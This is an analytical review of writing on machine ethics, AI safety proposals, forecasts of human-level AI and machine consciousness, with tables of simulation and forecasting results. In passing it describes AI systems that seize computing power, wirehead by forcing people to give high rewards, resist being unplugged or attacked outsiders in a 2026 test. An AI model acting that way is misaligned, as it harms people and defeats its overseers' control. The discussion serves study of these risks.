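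AIXI's reward reaches it from outside, as a number in its input. Potapov and Rodionov accept that a designer cannot simply build in the right goal, because a newborn agent lacks the concepts needed to express it, such as a person or happiness. Even an apparently safe built-in goal such as curiosity gives an agent reason to seize more computing power. People could instead reward the agent whenever it behaves well, but an agent that values rewards has reason to wirehead, for instance by forcing people to send high rewards.

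Potapov and Rodionov conclude that rewards should only start the learning of values. At first the agent learns which states of the world are associated with approval. It then stores the values of those states and pursues the states themselves, partly or wholly ignoring new rewards. As it forms more abstract concepts, it bases their values on the earlier ones. They compare this to raising children, whom parents teach by appealing to values the children already have. They are not worried about a newborn AGI, since it cannot plan a dangerous act for which it has no concepts. This is reassuring only while the AGI's values develop at least as fast as its abilities.

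They tested whether storing values worked in a small simulated world, where an agent passed through ten layers of five states and returned to the start. Moves earned ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, and one bad action also carried a "social" penalty of 100. After a training period, they changed all the ordinary rewards at random. One agent continued to receive the penalty. The other two no longer received it, but one of them had stored the values it had learned. The table gives the percentage of bad states for each agent.

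| Simulated world | Penalty continues | Penalty stops, nothing stored | Penalty stops, values stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have certain results | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Actions have chance results | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Chance results, regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

Stored values worked about as well as continued supervision. However, the bad action was always the same, and its penalty was a hundred times the largest ordinary reward. The agent therefore showed that it could remember a warning, but it was not tested on recognising new dangers of a similar kind, which its values would have to help it do in the real world.

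Because permanent teaching by hand would be difficult, Potapov and Rodionov also want the agent to work out other agents' values from their effects on the world. It must first discover that other agents exist, which it does by comparing the lengths of two descriptions of its history, one with another agent and one without. The description with another agent starts out longer because it must specify how that agent learns and what it wants. If this takes 1,000 extra bits but saves half a bit on each observation, that description becomes the shorter one after 2,000 observations. If there is no other agent, it remains longer.

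To find out what the other agent wants, the learner repeats one action whenever it is in a certain state and counts how often that state comes up. If the state comes up more often, this suggests that the other agent likes the action. In the simulations, the other agent received almost as much reward as it did when the learner could see its rewards directly.

The method detects purposeful behaviour, but a burglar can act as purposefully as a nurse, so the learner also needs to know whom to learn from. Potapov and Rodionov simply assume that the other agents are more mature, and at first even that their values are perfect. This is the main weakness of the proposal, because to tell mature agents from immature ones, the learner would need some of the values it does not yet have. Frequency is also a doubtful sign of desire, since people often repeat experiences they dislike, such as sitting in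 traffic every morning. Potapov and Rodionov leave open how to combine the values of different agents. They also ask whether the universe might count as an agent, in which case a universally empathic machine would adopt its values too.

### Could a machine reason its way to morality?

Kornai's machine would need no teacher. He considers agents that are autonomous, meaning that they act voluntarily for purposes, and rational, meaning that they can reason about the consequences of their own and others' actions. People have both abilities to some degree, and an AGI would have at least as much of each. Kornai applies to such agents an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who claimed in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must accept a basic moral principle or contradict itself. In outline, the agent has to reason as follows:

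1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard this purpose as good, at least good enough to act for.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore hold that others ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which is to claim a right to them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
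6. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground, so I must grant them the same right.
7. I ought therefore to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as my own.

Kornai concludes that AGIs of this kind would have to behave morally, provided that someone can formally show Gewirth's argument to be conclusive.

Gewirth's third step is close to Omohundro's starting point, since the chess robot also needs to stay free and in working order whatever its goal. Omohundro concludes that the robot will take what it needs from others, while Gewirth concludes that it must respect them, so the argument depends on the steps that follow.

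Müller reads Kornai as denying the orthogonality thesis, because a machine that becomes moral by being rational cannot combine great intelligence with just any final goal. Bostrom defended the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is useful whatever the end is, so a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs move nobody to act without a desire, but Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume. Even if some moral facts would motivate every fully rational being, he argued, a machine could be a superb planner and lack some further faculty needed to grasp them.

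Kornai could thus be right about fully rational agents and Bostrom about merely intelligent ones. But Gewirth claimed that his argument needs only consistency and ordinary reasoning about causes, which a superintelligence would presumably have. If Gewirth was right, Bostrom's distinction would do little to protect the thesis. Even then, a machine might accept the principle and fail to act on it. In Müller's summary, such an agent will come to understand what is moral, but many people understand what is moral and still don't act on it.

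A selfish but rational agent can reject the fourth step. It needs freedom and well-being, wants others not to interfere with them, and will fight anyone who does, but it does not have to think that others *ought* not to interfere. A chess player may need her queen to win, but she does not conclude that her opponent has a duty not to take it. Bernard Williams raised an objection of this kind in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

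Deryck Beyleveld, who defended Gewirth at length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), thinks the refusal is inconsistent. An agent that denies that others ought not to interfere has to accept that they may interfere, and it cannot accept this while insisting that it must have its freedom. The chess player can also do without her queen, whereas nobody can act without some freedom. But the selfish agent can decline to lay down any rule for others, whether a prohibition or a permission. Because it needs its freedom for everything it does, it has a very strong reason to defend that freedom, but this gives nobody else a reason to respect it. The objection seems to me better supported, though philosophers have not settled the question in four decades.

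In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof for the Principle of Generic Consistency in Isabelle/HOL* (2018), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs step by step, to derive Gewirth's principle from explicit premises. This version of the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion, but their work does not show that every rational agent has to accept the premises. Getting from what is good for me to what I owe others requires a premise that connects the two, and a selfish agent will reject that premise for the same reason it rejected the fourth step. Kornai's condition therefore remains unmet, because he needs a conclusive argument, not just a valid one.

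### Brundage's case against guarantees

Brundage argues that no method of machine ethics can guarantee good behaviour, because of obstacles in ethics itself, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. To see how these obstacles differ, suppose a system directs the only rescue boat in a flooded town where twenty households are waiting.

The system first needs a standard for deciding whether the boat should go to the house with the most people, the person in the greatest danger, or whoever called first. Moral theories disagree, and each has implications that many people find unacceptable. More computing power would not settle the question. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller emphasises this part of Brundage's case and describes the limits of machine ethics as deeply rooted in the nature of ethics.

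Suppose the town decides to save as many lives as possible. The boat can visit twenty households in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years. Better algorithms can skip most of the orders, but the system also has to consider how the water will rise and what other rescuers will do. It has only minutes, so it has to use shortcuts, which will sometimes miss the best plan.

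Even with unlimited computing power, the system would still depend on its information. A caller may exaggerate, a bridge may have collapsed since the last report, and the street in the worst trouble may have no telephone connection. The system can then send the boat to the wrong house, even with the right values and perfect reasoning.

In this example, none of the three proposals settles where the boat should go first. GOLEM needs a Goal Evaluator that already ranks the households, and the mature agents who might teach the system disagree about the ranking. Gewirth's principle requires respect for the well-being of all twenty but does not rank them.

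Brundage accepts that machine ethics can make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations. This is worth having for most machines, since people's ethical behaviour is not guaranteed either. The lack of a guarantee matters much more for a superintelligence whose first serious mistake might be irreversible. Brundage adds that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society, since a rescue system that behaved ethically might still be unable to save everyone if the town had bought only one boat.

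Experiments can now partly answer how much training can improve the odds. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test scores but did not improve the results of separate audits.

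This gives some support to Potapov and Rodionov, because values that a model learned in one setting carried over to another, a transfer their own simulation never tested. It supports Kornai less, because the trainers supplied the moral content, and no selfish machine worked it out by reasoning about its own agency. The success may also be unusual. Lindsey (2026), writing for another group at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

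## Whether human-level AI will come, and whether it would have a mind

How soon anyone needs a design like GOLEM depends on when somebody could build a machine that powerful. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh devoted most of their paper for the journal issue to whether forecasts of that date are useful at all.

### Why experts forecast AI badly

Armstrong and colleagues began with the psychology of expertise. James Shanteau, who compared experts across many professions, had found that their performance depends mainly on the kind of task. Experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks where feedback comes late or never. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but somebody who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait thirty years for the result. Nearly all the task features Shanteau listed count against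 AI forecasters, though they can improve their chances by splitting the problem into parts and building a simple model. Experts are often better at designing such models than at making predictions themselves.

The paper also distinguishes grind from insight. Grind is work that will reach its goal if people put in enough effort and money, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. The steady growth of computing power is an example. Insight means a new idea, and nobody knows when one will come. Armstrong and colleagues' example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. One can extrapolate a date for AI if it needs only faster computers, but any date has a very wide margin of error if AI needs several ideas as hard to find as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

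Past predictions fit this pessimism. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Even excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. Over a third of the predictions expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

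Famous cases were no more reassuring. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, were as well qualified as anyone. They expected ten men to make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as language and abstraction, and they were badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly argued in 1965 that ambiguity and context would defeat the programs of the time, but he also suggested that digital computers were near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues also drew forecasts from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about understanding that was not itself a forecast. One was that programs built on labelled symbols would fail, which they did. Another was that a project using brain-like components would do better than one using ordinary computers. That was undecided in 2014 and looks doubtful now,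 since the leading models run on digital chips.

### Kurzweil's 172 statements

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues broke these into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer judged at least ten statements in random order, and one judged them all. Because Kurzweil had evidently chosen 2009 as a round ten years after publication, a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

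| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

About 42% of the 531 assessments were "true" or "weakly true". One volunteer made nearly a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changes the shares by only about one percentage point. Another group, on the site Youtopia, was harsher and judged 57% false or weakly false, but it worked without randomisation or blinding.

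Investigations that Kurzweil himself commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 94%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of projecting trends in computing deserves more trust than his judgement, because he made poor use of feedback. They called a score of 42% impressive, given how specific many of the predictions were. They may be right, but they had no other forecaster's score on similar predictions to compare it with.

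In his editorial, Müller summed up the five case studies by calling the predictions "poor", especially the optimistic ones. This is harsher than the paper's own assessment. It fits the Dartmouth prediction, but Armstrong and colleagues found Dreyfus very prescient and Kurzweil surprisingly good, and they accepted the weaker half of Omohundro's thesis about drives.

### The misread column

The paper also reported that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found that this comparison rested on a mistake. The public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and one of its categories was "expert authority". This category seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople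 who relied on experts. It applied to 62 of the 95 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala accepted the correction and explained that there had been a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant. Armstrong then calculated new figures for four groups of forecasters. The table combines his percentages with medians from AI Impacts (2015), which give the year by which AI would be more likely than not according to half of each group's forecasts since 2000.

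| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ, although the medians for futurists and for others come from only six people each. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have entered the field because they were already optimists. These explanations can't be distinguished with these data.

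Sotala argued that the general case against trusting experts' predicted dates still holds. Experts still disagree widely, many of their dates have passed, and the psychology of expertise has not changed. He is right, but another part of the evidence is also weaker than it looked. Predictors seemed to keep placing AI about twenty years ahead across the decades, yet most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so we should expect some similarity.

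### The volumes' own forecasts, and later ones

According to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Ted Goertzel, a sociologist and Ben Goertzel's father, held that most progress so far had come from narrow systems. He forecast that for at least the next decade, and more likely for 25 years, further progress would depend increasingly on work towards general AI. This forecast has held up well. A single language model now writes code, translates and answers exam questions, tasks for which engineers used to build separate programs. Omohundro expected powerful autonomous systems within about a decade of writing, and the agents that attacked outsiders during the British test in July 2026 came only slightly later.

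Müller and Bostrom's poll was more systematic. They questioned four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in the two Oxford conferences of December 2012, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 (31%) replied, 72 of them from the Oxford group. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median year for an even chance was 2040 in the Oxford group and 2050 among the most cited authors.

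People who had travelled to a conference on AGI thus supplied over 40% of the answers. The definition also matters, because the questionnaire set a much lower standard than Müller's editorials do. It required the machine to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while the editorials describe the machine as surpassing human ability in nearly all respects.

A different kind of forecast now extrapolates from the measured performance of AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests these systems, measures the longest task a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable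 answers. If the doubling continued, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027.

That extrapolation covers only work that somebody can check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They therefore cannot yet do every intellectual task that people can, and forecasters who expect AGI soon have to assume that the models' judgement will improve as their coding has.

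Survey forecasts remain unstable. When AI Impacts questioned AI researchers in 2023, their combined answer gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. When the researchers in the 2023 survey were asked instead about machines that could take over every occupation, the date was 2116, though a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. One would expect such shifts from experts at a task that suits them badly.

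More frequent polling at least lets forecasters correct themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of scientists, economists and successful forecasters that answers questions every month. The round described in the post ended on 11 May 2026, half a year before a result that few forecasters expected.

### The Riemann hypothesis

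On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Armstrong and colleagues had asked how anyone could predict this event. One method is to look at other conjectures. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives notable conjectures a half-life of about a hundred years, so an open one has about a 0.7% chance of being resolved in any given year, however old it is. In 2014, this method would have given about an 8% chance of a proof by the end of 2026. Another method is to ask forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports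 that the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users had not updated their entries, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

The paper was therefore right that insight is hard to predict. But the proof also blurs the paper's distinction between insight and grind. If a company can get new ideas by running better models for longer, the supply of insight starts to depend on effort and money, and trends become more informative. Trends still can't be used to date particular discoveries. Extrapolating METR's earlier measurements in July 2026 would not have shown that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved four months later.

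### Bishop's three arguments

In his chapter for the 2016 book, J. Mark Bishop argues that no amount of such progress would give a computer understanding, consciousness or insight. He concludes that there is no good reason to fear superintelligence.

He follows Searle on understanding. Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he cannot read. He matches symbols to symbols, and people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers, but nobody in the room understands Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer following the same instructions understands no more than he does. Armstrong and colleagues reply that the argument persuades only people who already share Searle's intuitions that what seems true of the man in the room is also true of the program, and that human brains do something other than process symbols.

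Bishop calls his own argument about consciousness "dancing with pixies". A computer running a program passes through a series of states, and so does a stone as its atoms move. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that one can always draw up a key that matches the stone's states to the program's. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, the stone would be conscious too, and there would be little minds, or pixies, everywhere. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough. David Chalmers and others object that the computer, unlike the stone, would have behaved differently if its input had been different. Bishop answers that things that never happened cannot affect what a system feels now.

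Bishop's argument about insight draws on one that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed. Kurt Gödel had shown that for any consistent formal system containing arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". The system cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that people can see that G is true but a machine following the system's rules cannot, so the human mind is not a machine. Armstrong and colleagues reply that Lucas tacitly assumes a computer program is a perfect formal system that proves everything its rules allow. Real programs do not do this, and neither do people, who also hold inconsistent beliefs and manage well enough.

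Only the argument about insight could limit what machines can do. Searle allows that a computer might behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing, and a machine without consciousness could likewise pass every test of ability. Even Gödel's theorem shows only that a consistent system cannot prove one sentence constructed for the purpose. That is no reason to think the system could not find a cure for cancer or devise a plan to seize power. The Riemann hypothesis was evidently within reach of a formal system, since there is a proof of it in Lean, which is one.

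The proof does not refute Lucas, because Claude was not trying to prove a Gödel sentence. It does count against Bishop if insight means what mathematicians usually mean, an idea that opens up a problem. An older proof of a related result uses multiplicity (roughly, how many times over a function equals zero at a point), which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting and Claude then suggested a substitute for multiplicity, a chain of √X operations for a sum of length X. Near the end, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me".

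Bishop has also argued that a person working with a computer will always do better than a computer alone. Alpöge's months of work with Claude fit that claim. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. People may still add something on the hardest problems, but on many others they now do little more than pose the question.

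Bishop worries most about military AI, especially weapons that decide for themselves when to attack. He fears them because AI is not good enough to be trusted with that decision and could escalate a conflict by mistake. This concern is serious, but it undermines his reassurance about other kinds of AI, because if a weapon without understanding or consciousness can start a war, a more capable machine without them can also be dangerous.

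### Emulations that might suffer

Whether machines can feel matters much more to the question of how people should treat them. Anders Sandberg's paper in the journal issue, *Ethics of brain emulations*, is about whole brain emulation. Researchers would probably emulate laboratory animals long before people. An emulated mouse in a simulated experiment might suffer as much as the original mouse if the right organisation of a brain is enough for feeling, but if Bishop is right, it would feel nothing because it is only a program.

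Sandberg leaves this question open and proposes that, without an answer, we should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original system and treat it accordingly. An experiment too cruel for a mouse would then be too cruel for an emulated mouse. The rule is often easy to follow, because experimenters can block the output of the emulated pain system, which acts as a perfect painkiller without side effects. But this works only if they know which parts of the brain produce suffering. If they miss some, the emulation could suffer without anyone noticing.

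The argument for the rule is that one possible mistake is worse than the other. Giving a painkiller to a program that feels nothing wastes a little effort, but withholding one from a program that feels pain is cruel, and a laboratory could repeat that cruelty in thousands of copies. The rule works for emulations because people already have views about how the originals should be treated. But a language model is not a copy of any animal, so the rule gives no guidance about Claude.

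### Müller's doubts

Müller suspected that whether machines could feel was inseparable from whether they would be dangerous. He suggested that an agent may need the capacity for pleasure and pain to have goals, as opposed to a utility function in the technical sense. If so, any machine with real goals would also be a moral patient, a being to which people owe decent treatment. In 2016 he complained that Bostrom's book dismissed consciousness in a footnote.

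The footnote is enough to explain the danger, because Omohundro's chess robot needs a utility function only in the technical sense to resist being unplugged. Müller's point matters for the remedies, because if a machine with goals can suffer, switching it off, rewriting its values or running it through thousands of tests may wrong it. None of the safety proposals in the volumes addresses this possibility.

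He also doubted whether rigorous work was possible yet, because nobody knew what form superintelligence would take. It might have no individuality or body, and it might be so much more intelligent than people that they could never understand it, and therefore could not control it. He feared that the field would look like theological speculation, and by 2016 he had added "ideological fervour" to the comparison.

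Part of this difficulty has gone, now that researchers have capable systems to test. The Riemann proof also weakens the argument that people cannot control what they cannot understand. Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and checking the proof does not explain it. Yet people could confirm within a day that it was correct by using several independent checking programs. Omohundro's plan relied on this kind of checking. He wrote in 2013 that proof checkers are short enough for people to verify directly and could support trust in much more complex systems. But mathematicians had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis to check the proof against, and Omohundro's plan still has no exact statement of safety outside the computer.
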